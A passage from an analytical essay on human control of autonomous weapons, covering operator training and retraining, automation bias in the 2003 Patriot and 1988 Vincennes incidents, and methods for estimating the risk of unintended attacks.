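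Commanders need their own exercises. Devitt proposes simulations that slow down fast systems so that people can work through each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as those on long undersea patrols. The commander would use the results to set out what the system may do while nobody can reach it. This "advance control directive" is modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The commander who signs it would need to know the system intimately, while more senior leaders could manage with a summary of its mission parameters and main decision points.

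Devitt counts probabilistic reasoning among the skills that such a commander can learn. As a simple exercise, commanders could calculate the expected number of false alarms from the recogniser's error rates and an estimate of the traffic before they approve a search area. The directive is a proposal. Slow practice will not prepare a crew to react at full speed, but it suits decisions that commanders have to make before launch.

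The whole unit should then exercise together, with real radios, neighbouring units and an opposing team that jams signals and sets out decoys. A simulator may not reveal that a warning about a fault never reached the crew on the next shift.

The final assessment needs to include enough faults to separate good operators from poor ones. The calculation below assumes that a good operator notices 90 per cent of faults and a poor one 60 per cent, that the pass mark stays at 80 per cent, and that each fault is an independent test.

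| Faults in the test | Needed to pass | Good operators who pass | Poor operators who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

In a test with only five faults, a third of the poor operators would receive a certificate. A pass mark therefore means little unless the rules also set the length of the test.

Refresher courses should come before operators forget too much. A force can find out when that is by retesting some crews without notice after one, three and six months. Skill and calibrated trust may fade at different rates. For example, an operator who still operates the system correctly may have become complacent after months without a false alarm.

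### When an update makes training wrong

Crews train on a particular version of a weapon, and a software update can make that training out of date. Suppose the old software made a munition return to its launch point when it lost its radio link, and the new software makes it continue its search. A crew trained on the old version will wait for the munition to come back while it is still looking for targets. A crew with no expectation would be safer, because it might check what the munition does when the link is lost.

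Updates that improve a system can also lead operators to make mistakes. If half of the alarms near quarries used to be false, an experienced operator will have learned to reject them. Once an update enables the recogniser to tell excavators from tanks, the same habit makes the operator reject real tanks. Puscas describes a related problem, "habit transfer", in which people treat a new interface as if it were the one they already know.

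The US Department of Defense requires further tests when a system changes after its initial operational testing, partly to identify any new operating states, and it requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for more testing. It does not expressly tie retraining to either. The draft of the GGE on LAWS likewise asks states to review significant modifications for compliance with humanitarian law, without mentioning the crews. An armed force could close the gap by retraining whenever one of these things happens:

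- The update changes the target profile, the recogniser or the strength of evidence it requires.
- The weapon behaves differently after a lost link, an abort order or an arrival at its boundary.
- A display or control changes its meaning, position or timing.
- The unit moves to different terrain, or the enemy adopts a new countermeasure, even if the software stays the same.
- An incident or an unannounced test shows that crews misunderstand the weapon.

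Not every trigger for retraining requires a full course. Operators may need ten minutes of practice after a button is moved, but a new recogniser calls for another session with seeded faults. Before an update goes out, somebody who knows the training should decide how much retraining it requires, and each certificate should name the software version it covers.

Operators are harder to train on weapons that continue to learn in service. Puscas points out that instructors cannot show operators how such a system will develop, because it will learn different things in the field from those it learned in training. Two munitions of the same model could behave differently after a month in different places. The Geneva draft would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. That would keep the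 area and duration of an attack stable, but learning could still change what the recogniser classifies as a tank. Freezing the model while it is in use and releasing what it has learned as a tested version would make training much simpler.

### How much is known about what works

Most of the programme above is based on reasoning about how operators fail. Neither the American directive nor the Australian policy cites an experiment on training. In 2022, Puscas described research on training people and AI systems to work together as in its early stages. The Patriot battery accidents of 2003 are evidence that inadequate training is dangerous, but they don't show which training method would have prevented the accidents.

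Devitt cites research from 2021 in which training in processing uncertain information, away from time pressure, helped people to decide faster in real time. This supports teaching commanders to reason about probabilities in the classroom. Operators also need to notice faults, however, and deciding faster will not necessarily help them do that.

Research on attention suggests that training has limits. According to Puscas, some people are better than others at staying alert while supervising a machine, so selection matters as well as training. But even well-selected and trained operators make more errors the longer they do repetitive supervision, so shorter shifts might reduce errors more than another week of lessons. Puscas also discusses introducing autonomous functions gradually, so that operators come to understand the system and learn when to return to manual control. This is plausible,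 but an army that receives a finished weapon in wartime may not have that option.

Evidence from other industries is useful mainly for identifying which situations crews should practice. Preliminary studies of automated cars, which Puscas also describes, found particular danger between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they thought the car was doing more than it was. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found about handovers on ships. Agreement between two quite different kinds of vehicle makes it more likely that weapon crews have the same weakness, but it doesn't show how much practice reduces it. Zhang and colleagues recommend realistic simulators for training remote operators, but a weapon crew may have only seconds to respond, compared with minutes for a ship's operator, and it faces an enemy trying to deceive the machine.

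A direct test would assign crews at random to two courses and compare how many unannounced faults they notice some weeks later. If each crew faced a single fault, the trial would need about 80 crews on each course to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 80 per cent in the share of faults noticed, at the usual significance level. With ten faults per crew, 20 to 25 crews on each course might be enough, assuming a moderate correlation between the results of each crew. This would be expensive for a small force, but not for a large one that already trains hundreds of crews a year, because it could assign crews at random to courses it was going to run anyway.

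### A conscript with five days of training

A hypothetical conscript gets five days (40 hours) of training on a munition that searches for vehicles, then serves for 26 weeks while the software changes every three weeks. An army that is losing crews and adapting to a new enemy countermeasure every month could easily train and deploy operators this way.

Five days is enough to teach the basic rules and practise launching and aborting, but probably not to establish calibrated trust. At a realistic rate of one false alarm in 20, the 20-fault test in the table would take more than 13 hours, a third of the course. The examiner could shorten the test by making faults more frequent, but would then learn less about how the conscript behaves on a quiet night.

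Half a day of retraining for each of the eight updates would add 32 hours, nearly as long as the original course. If only three updates changed the weapon's behaviour, retraining would take 12 hours, which a unit might be able to schedule. But somebody has to identify those updates correctly, and the developers may not realise which changes matter to a crew.

Reducing the number of judgements that a conscript has to make would be better than making the conscript approve every attack, which helps little if the conscript falls into automation bias. A fully trained commander could fix the search area, the duration and the types of target, and the controls could prevent the conscript from widening them. The commander could also confine the weapon to places where reconnaissance has found no civilian vehicles. The conscript would then need to recognise a short list of warning signs and stop the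 attack when one appeared. These measures move the burden to the commander, who has to keep up with every version of the weapon, but one commander can serve several crews and usually stays longer than a conscript.

The army could also release updates in two streams. Fixes that don't change the weapon's behaviour would go out at once, while changes to the target-recognition software or the controls would wait for a combined release every 12 weeks, with a day of training. If the old version stops working against the enemy's decoys during the wait, the unit should probably stop using the weapon near civilians until its crews have practised on the new version.

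An army fighting for survival may argue that a half-trained operator with a precise weapon does less harm than a well-trained crew firing unguided artillery. This may be true in some places, depending on how often half-trained operators miss the weapon's errors. The army can measure this in an afternoon by testing its own conscripts on a simulator. Until it has done so, a certificate limited to one software version, one type of target and one kind of terrain is easier to defend than a general one. The certificate would expire when any of these changes.

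## Whether trained operators catch a machine's mistakes

Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons keep a person at the console to approve or veto attacks. This protects people only if operators notice when the machine is wrong and intervene. Evidence from combat suggests that even trained crews often fail to do so, partly because of how armies design the systems and teach people to use them.

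### The argument for a human fail-safe

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares the operator to a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. A faulty autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If a person has to approve each attack, somebody has a chance to notice the fault between attacks.

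In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini set a stricter standard, under which human control should prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive collateral damage. Suppose a fault makes a weapon misidentify ten buses, and the operator notices and stops it only after the first strike. The operator has worked as a circuit breaker by preventing nine attacks, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would still count the first strike as a failure.

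Either way, the argument needs four premises:

1. People make different mistakes from machines.
2. The operator can see that something is wrong.
3. There is time to act.
4. The operator will act.

All four held in an incident over Serbia in April 1999 that Scharre recounts. The crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon by remote control towards a suspected radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, its camera picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

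This officer was guiding a single weapon by hand, which required watching its camera. Someone supervising a dozen autonomous munitions might not be looking at the right camera feed during those twelve seconds.

### Whether people and machines make different mistakes

Amoroso and Tamburrini point to tests in which learned models made strange and potentially catastrophic errors that a person would easily detect. People can also use knowledge that nobody has programmed into the machine, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. He was the duty officer when a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. It was a false alarm, triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

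Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch this kind of error, but we can't use it to estimate how often people do, since the story is famous because he got it right.

People and machines can also make the same mistake, since a good decoy or an out-of-date map may fool both. Suppose a weapon recommends 100 wrong targets. An operator who misses one error in ten would let 10 bad attacks go ahead. But if whatever confused the machine also tends to confuse the operator, who then misses six in ten, 60 would go ahead. This is another reason to score operators separately on the cases the machine gets wrong.

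### What the operator can see, and how quickly

Complicated systems can confuse their operators. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators faced about 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. He thinks it is wrong to call their mistakes human error, because they were acting on the best information they had.

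A weapon operator often has an easier task, since stopping an attack doesn't require a diagnosis. Petrov, for example, didn't need to know about the clouds. But the operator does need evidence that the machine hasn't already interpreted. Amoroso and Tamburrini want weapons to carry devices that extend human senses as well as sensors that infer what an object is. An operator with a video feed can see that what the machine labeled a tank is actually a bus, but an operator who sees only a tank symbol can't check it.

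Lack of time is a more serious problem. Scharre notes that in chess games where players have only 30 to 60 seconds per move, a human partner adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors. He expected the same to become true of slower games as computers improved. Air defence crews often have about as little time as players in the faster games, and much less practice with the particular situation they face.

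Some designs reduce what the person has to do in that time. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. The operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The software tracks aircraft better than the operator does, but the operator may notice something the software was never designed to handle.

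### Automation bias and its neighbours

The premise that the operator will act is the one that automation bias threatens most directly. An operator with this bias has contrary evidence, or could easily get it, but accepts the machine's output anyway. From the outside this can look much like several other things:

| | What happens | How it shows in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator gives the machine's output too much weight | Approves a false alarm despite a contradictory reading on the screen |
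| Complacency | The operator stops checking because the system has worked well for so long | Looks at fewer readings after a long run of correct alarms |
| Loss of vigilance | Attention fades during a long watch | Misses more in the fourth hour than in the first, and recovers after a break |
| Justified trust | The operator relies on the machine as much as its record warrants | Checks more when the sensors degrade |

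Complacency and automation bias often occur together, and complacency can lead to automation bias, but they need different remedies. A shorter shift helps a tired operator, but rest does not change an operator's belief that the system is always right.

Accidents also happen when an operator's trust in the machine is justified. If one alarm in 1,000 is false and the operator can't tell which, approving all 1,000 may be reasonable, but one approval will still be a mistake. An accident alone therefore doesn't prove that the operator was biased. Investigators have to ask what else the operator knew or could have found out.

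Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the bias to what makes AI useful. Systems that reduce people's mental work also encourage them to hand over their judgement. If so, designers cannot remove the risk entirely without giving up some of the benefit.

### What experiments show

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some had help from an adviser described as an AI and others from one described as a human analyst. The descriptions also varied in how competent they made the adviser sound.

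People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it (algorithm aversion). Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This pattern is worrying for anyone planning a short course, because a few days of instruction might bring a sceptical recruit to the level of knowledge at which people rely on AI too readily. But the experiment can't show that instruction would have this effect, because it randomly assigned people's advisers, not their knowledge of AI. People who know a lot about AI probably also differ from others in education, age and occupation. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing that a particular weapon confuses excavators with tanks.

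A survey of civilians can include far more people than any air defence school could provide, and random assignment lets researchers tell whether a description of the adviser caused a difference in people's answers. A tendency found in nine countries is also less likely to be a quirk of one army's culture.

However, respondents at home don't believe they are under missile attack, haven't been kept awake all night, and don't have a superior officer waiting for an answer. Training could also make crews better or worse than civilians at catching the system's mistakes. A civilian sample will probably exaggerate the problem if instructors teach crews to question the system, and may understate it if they teach crews to trust it.

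The evidence on trained crews is more directly relevant but much less systematic. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with American air defence systems. He reports that errors like those behind the 2003 accidents still occur when the Army tests Patriot upgrades, particularly when a test departs from the script and crews meet a situation they have not trained for. His account supports the view that trained people make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but he does not report how often.

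### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the most detailed account. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. They queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded signal, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

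By then several other things had gone wrong. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to contact its headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent fit them.

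The crew's IFF check mostly repeated one of the computer's own tests. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Waiting would have been more useful, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Scharre (like Amoroso and Tamburrini) uses the Patriot cases as examples of automation bias. The evidence that the crew that shot down the Tornado showed this bias is mixed. The British inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had fired in "perceived self-defense". They had little information that contradicted the computer and believed that they were about to be hit. There is better evidence that the Army had taught its crews to rely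 on the system too much. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened despite a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The screens then showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference.

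According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making the launchers ready allowed them to fire, and one did. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and apparently picked up a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby, and the pilot died.

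The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The second look depended on someone remembering a setting during an apparent missile attack. Crews already had reason to doubt their screens. A CBS report, quoted in a Register article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, described operators who saw incoming missiles that sometimes weren't there and wondered whether the computer had generated them. Operators who knew the system made mistakes still had to work out which tracks were false.

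An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias.

### What investigators concluded about supervision

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board thought the system's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the war. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

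Even if Patriot had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. A crew that had trained for a mass attack would have expected almost every alarm to be real.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley is less confident that people can supervise such a system at all. He thinks humans are very poor at watching an automated process for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A general described the problem to his organisation as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley also thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

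These conclusions are compatible if the operator's job changes. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. An operator who has to make decisions during the engagement, such as confirming a track's origin, is more likely to know what is happening than one who waits to press a stop button. But these decisions take time that a crew facing many missiles may not have.

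Hawley warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, but the Army still reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 2003 it has added similar incidents to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient.

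The shootdowns give some support to Scharre's more modest claim that people stop a fault from repeating. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft. But people did not remove the danger after a Patriot shot down the Tornado. Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. The Air Force finally ended the shootdowns by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That would have been disastrous if Iraq had kept launching missiles, since the Air Force could rarely have approved a shot in time.

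### USS Vincennes: a working system and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, had provided essentially correct data, but the crew misread them.

The Airbus was climbing on a commercial route and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and associated it with a signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain decided to fire only a few minutes after the airliner took off. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the error largely to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected.

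It would have helped the crew of Vincennes to trust their computer more, and the Patriot crews to trust theirs less. Telling operators to be sceptical is therefore useful only if they also learn what to be sceptical of. The Aegis displays did contribute to the mistake on Vincennes, because the large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and operators had to compare successive altitude readings during combat. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than another week of training.

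*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology quite differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias or reduce it. It also warns that mishaps remain possible even when an organisation manages these well. Another of its case studies found that interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

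### When a human check makes things worse

Critics of human approval argue that it adds delay and new errors. Hawley has doubts about Patriot but accepts that a highly automated mode is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles. Operators who trust the system too little and insist on examining each track could let missiles through.

Whether an operator's check helps depends on the share of alarms that are false. Suppose an operator rejects 60 per cent of false alarms but also 4 per cent of real ones. In a mass attack with 95 real missiles and 5 false alarms, the operator would prevent 3 mistaken shots and let about 4 missiles through. With 9 real missiles and 2 false alarms, the numbers of real engagements and mistaken shootdowns in Iraq, the operator would on average prevent 1.2 mistaken shots and let 0.4 missiles through.

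More generally, suppose an operator catches a share *c* of *F* false alarms and wrongly rejects a share *r* of *T* real ones. If each mistaken shot does harm *a* and each missed target does harm *b*, the operator's check reduces total harm when *cFa* is greater than *rTb*. The same operator, with the same skill, may meet this condition one day and fail it the next because *F*, *T*, *a* and *b* can change. The formula leaves out the delay from checking, which would make some interceptions fail even when the operator's decision was correct.

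This is a good argument for automatic modes in missile defence, but it doesn't carry over easily to weapons that search for targets. A munition searching for parked vehicles can usually wait thirty seconds without anyone dying because of the delay. Scharre similarly argues that little is lost by asking for approval with weapons that target people, because attackers on foot move so much more slowly than missiles.

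Amoroso and Tamburrini accommodate the objection by proposing a default rule with exceptions. Normally a person would choose the target, possibly from a list that software suggests. States could agree to let a person merely approve the machine's choice in some cases, for instance against objectives that planners had already selected. For systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people inside, states might accept a person supervising with a veto. The proposal would prohibit weapons that attack with no further human involvement. The arrangement is sensible, though a veto over a system that reacts in a split second may be nearly useless. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that such systems may need special rules, such as colours on the display that show how closely an object resembles a known projectile.

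### Reducing over-reliance

**Assigning fewer weapons to each operator** gives more time for each decision. If twelve munitions each raise an alarm every six minutes, their supervisor has 30 seconds for each alarm, compared with 90 seconds for a supervisor of four. If a proper check takes a minute, the operator with twelve munitions will have to approve some alarms unchecked, however good the training was. Going from twelve munitions per operator to four requires three times as many operators. A force could also assign too few weapons to each operator, because someone with almost nothing to do will find it hard to stay alert.

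**Requiring a reason for each approval** makes the operator look for evidence. The operator might have to record a feature that the machine has not mentioned, such as visible tracks, and confirm that no people are nearby. A menu with "matches target profile" at the top would not help, because operators would soon select it without thinking. Even a well-designed form could become the kind of rote drill that the Army's own board criticised after 2003. The requirement still seems worthwhile where there is time, especially if supervisors read some of the reasons and ask about them.

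**A second source** could prevent more errors than either, provided it is independent of the machine. The recogniser in the earlier example flagged 19 tanks and 20 other vehicles. Suppose a second source confirms 90 per cent of the tanks and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the others. About 17 tanks and 2 other vehicles remain, so roughly nine in ten confirmed targets are correct. If the second source tends to make the same mistakes as the recogniser and wrongly confirms 70 per cent of the other vehicles, 14 of them remain and only 55 per cent of confirmed targets are correct. A scout who can see the quarry may therefore help much more than a second camera. Before relying on a second source, somebody should check whether the machine has already used it, as Patriot had with the missing IFF reply.

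**Seeded test errors** are false alarms that the system inserts during real duty and cancels before any weapon can fire. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The method gives operators practice at rejecting false alarms and lets a commander measure how often they fail to reject them. If an operator catches 28 of 40 seeded errors in a month, the measured rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 82 per cent.

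Seeded errors could be dangerous in combat. An operator might dismiss a real missile as another test, or the function that cancels the shot might fail. They are safer on quiet watches with the launchers physically disconnected, though operators who know about the disconnection may behave differently. Seeded errors also need to resemble the machine's actual mistakes, because an operator who catches an absurd error, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, may still miss an excavator mistaken for a tank.

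These remedies depend heavily on decisions that engineers and buyers make before operators are involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a weapon's brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to an enemy are design problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once the weapon is in service. The advocacy group wants certification before the government awards a contract. The case of Patriot mostly supports this view, since its operators could not narrow the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile or add decision points to the automatic mode. But the Army changed its crews' training and procedures after 2003, so some of the conditions for oversight can still change once a weapon is in service.

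The Geneva group's drafts also included a provision on automation bias among their measures for reducing risk. A state could claim to meet such a general duty by adding a lecture on the subject to its operator course. Under a stricter reading, the state would have to measure how many of the machine's errors its crews catch in conditions like those they will serve in, and limit the weapon's use if they catch too few.

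## How the risk of an unintended attack is estimated

A state that wants to limit a weapon's use needs to know how often the weapon will make mistakes, how much harm each mistake could do, and how often crews will catch them. New weapons have no long record of use, so engineers and commanders have to estimate these figures. Three published methods can give quite different estimates for the same weapon.

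### Hazard, probability, severity and exposure

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a target-recognition system that mistakes excavators for tanks. American safety engineers call the harmful event a mishap, which here is an unintended attack. Risk combines the probability of the mishap with its severity, or how bad it would be.

The word "exposure" has two meanings. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use it for everything within a hazard's reach, such as the villagers and power lines in a munition's search area. Engineers also use it for the amount of use over which they count failures, such as flight hours or missile firings. A failure rate cannot be interpreted without this second kind of exposure, because a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per hour becomes about 2.4 per cent over a day.

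Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers and commanders have taken precautions. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), a standard for American weapon programmes, required the appropriate authority to formally accept this risk. Its successor, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), does not define the term but still requires an authority to accept the known risks before a programme exposes people to them.

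An estimate should separate harm to civilians, harm to friendly forces and escalation between states, because a precaution against one can increase the risk of another. For example, moving a search area away from friendly troops may bring it closer to a town. Escalation is the hardest to estimate, because it can happen even when the weapon recognises its target correctly. Scharre describes an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis, which could attack a legitimate enemy target when nobody intended an attack. The harm would depend largely on how the enemy's government reacted.

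### A hypothetical munition

A hypothetical loitering munition circles over an area for up to ten hours, looking for armoured vehicles. It has one warhead, so it can attack only once, and nobody can communicate with it after launch. Its testers estimate the chance of an unintended engagement at 0.1 per cent per flight hour. An army launches 50 of these munitions, all with the same software, over a district with several villages. For simplicity, this example assumes that the munitions find no real targets.

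Each munition has a 0.999 chance of completing an hour without an unintended engagement, so its chance of completing a ten-hour flight without one is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. The risk of at least one unintended engagement per munition is therefore about 1 per cent.

Fifty munitions flying ten hours each fly 500 hours in total. If there is an independent 0.001 chance of an unintended engagement in each flight hour, the chance of none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent. The expected number is 0.5 per operation, so 100 such operations would lead to about 50 unintended engagements.

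### The system-safety matrix

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme identifies hazards, rates the risk of each, reduces it, verifies the reduction and tracks the hazard for the rest of the system's life. The department amended the standard in September 2023, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, still refers to it.

Engineers first choose a severity category. Catastrophic covers any death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss a day of work or a loss of at least $100,000, and Negligible covers anything less. The categories also have thresholds for environmental damage.

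They then choose a probability level and read off the risk. The figures in the second column are examples from an appendix, and programmes may replace them with their own.

| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
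| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The hypothetical munition could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic. A chance of 0.1 per cent per hour is at the very bottom of the Occasional range. Together, these two ratings make the risk High.

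If engineers reduce the rate to 0.09 per cent per flight hour, the probability becomes Remote and the risk falls to Serious, although the chance of at least one unintended engagement among the 50 munitions falls only from 39 to 36 per cent. If the programme measures the rate per flight instead, it is about 0.9 per cent and the risk is High again. The choice of exposure unit can therefore change the rating of the same weapon. The Remote level is also very broad. Over 500 flight hours, the chance of at least one failure ranges from 0.05 per cent at the bottom of the level to 39 per cent at the top.

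These boundaries have no deep justification. According to a presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association, a committee set them, and the figure of one in a million came from the munitions field, where it seemed impossible to reach.

Software gets separate treatment, because programmes cannot base the probability that a software function will fail on historical data. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has:

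1. **Autonomous:** it controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** there is time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or for an operator to carry out a planned response to a warning.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** something or someone else must complete the software's command, and there are several independent protections.
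4. **Influential:** it informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap.
5. **No safety impact.**

The category and severity determine how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. The munition is in the first category and its failures could be catastrophic, so engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. If they leave any of this out, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

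Adding a radio recall that operators have time to use would move the munition to the second category, but the required work would stay the same. If a person had to approve each attack and the munition had the independent protections of the third category, analysis of the code would no longer be required, but all the other work would be.

When nobody knows how likely software is to fail, it makes sense to devote more effort to software that could do more damage. This works less well for a recognition system trained by machine learning, because reading its code reveals little about what it will identify as a tank. In a 2023 conference talk, Green pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

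According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendment that September added a definition of civilian harm and listed reducing such harm as an example of a requirement that programmes should identify. The changes she lists do not alter the severity categories, so one death and 200 deaths are both still classed as Catastrophic.

### Damage before anyone can intervene

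Scharre's method gives the size of a possible accident as much weight as its probability. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do after failing and before a person could correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, the kind of target, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people need to notice the failure and act. Commanders also have to consider every weapon of that type in use, because all of them may have the same flaw.

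He illustrates this with weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker. HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. A hypothetical autonomous drone might search for 8 to 24 hours with several missiles. If the seeker mistook civilian radars for military ones, HARM could hit a civilian radar only if one came into view during its short flight. The Harpy would have far longer to find one but could attack only once. The drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

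For the 50 munitions, the worst case is 50 unintended engagements. Suppose the army adds a working recall, and a shared fault then makes the munitions attack wrong targets at an even rate over one hour. If operators need 12 minutes to notice the fault and recall the remaining munitions, about 10 will already have struck. If they need 24 minutes, about 20 will have struck. Launching 10 at a time and checking the results before the next launch would also limit unintended engagements to 10, even without a recall, but the operation would take much longer.

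A weapon that fails can cause problems even if it attacks nothing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. If ten munitions ignore a recall, the army may have to keep its own troops out of the district until the munitions run out of fuel.

Damage potential leaves out how likely the worst case is. Scharre says that militaries must consider both potential damage and likelihood, but he offers no rule for weighing a rare disaster against more frequent small accidents.

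### A framework from climate research

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which risk results from the interaction of four determinants:

- **Hazard** includes the weapon's degree of autonomy, its warhead, its range, and weaknesses in its target recognition.
- **Exposure** covers the people, objects and environment within reach, and also legal and ethical values.
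- **Vulnerability** is what makes them more likely to suffer harm, such as a disability that prevents someone from leaving, or a crew's lack of training.
- **Response** covers measures that reduce the risk, such as geographical limits, remote deactivation, audits and rules on liability.

The components of these determinants can add up, reinforce one another or trigger one another. For example, jamming may cut the radio link, so that nobody can move the search area when a column of refugees enters it. Outside pressures also affect the risk, as when a political crisis leads a government to deploy a weapon before its tests are complete. Regulation can create risks too, for instance by preventing the use of a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians.

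Assessors then place the risk on a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, each band covering 20 percentage points. Each position on the grid is rated negligible, low, high or extreme. If the severity is major, the hypothetical munition's 1 per cent chance per flight is a low risk, but the 39 per cent chance across all 50 munitions is a high one. One severity level lower, the risk from one munition is negligible, but the risk from all 50 is still high. A state that assessed each munition separately could therefore approve all 50 as low risk even though their combined risk is high.

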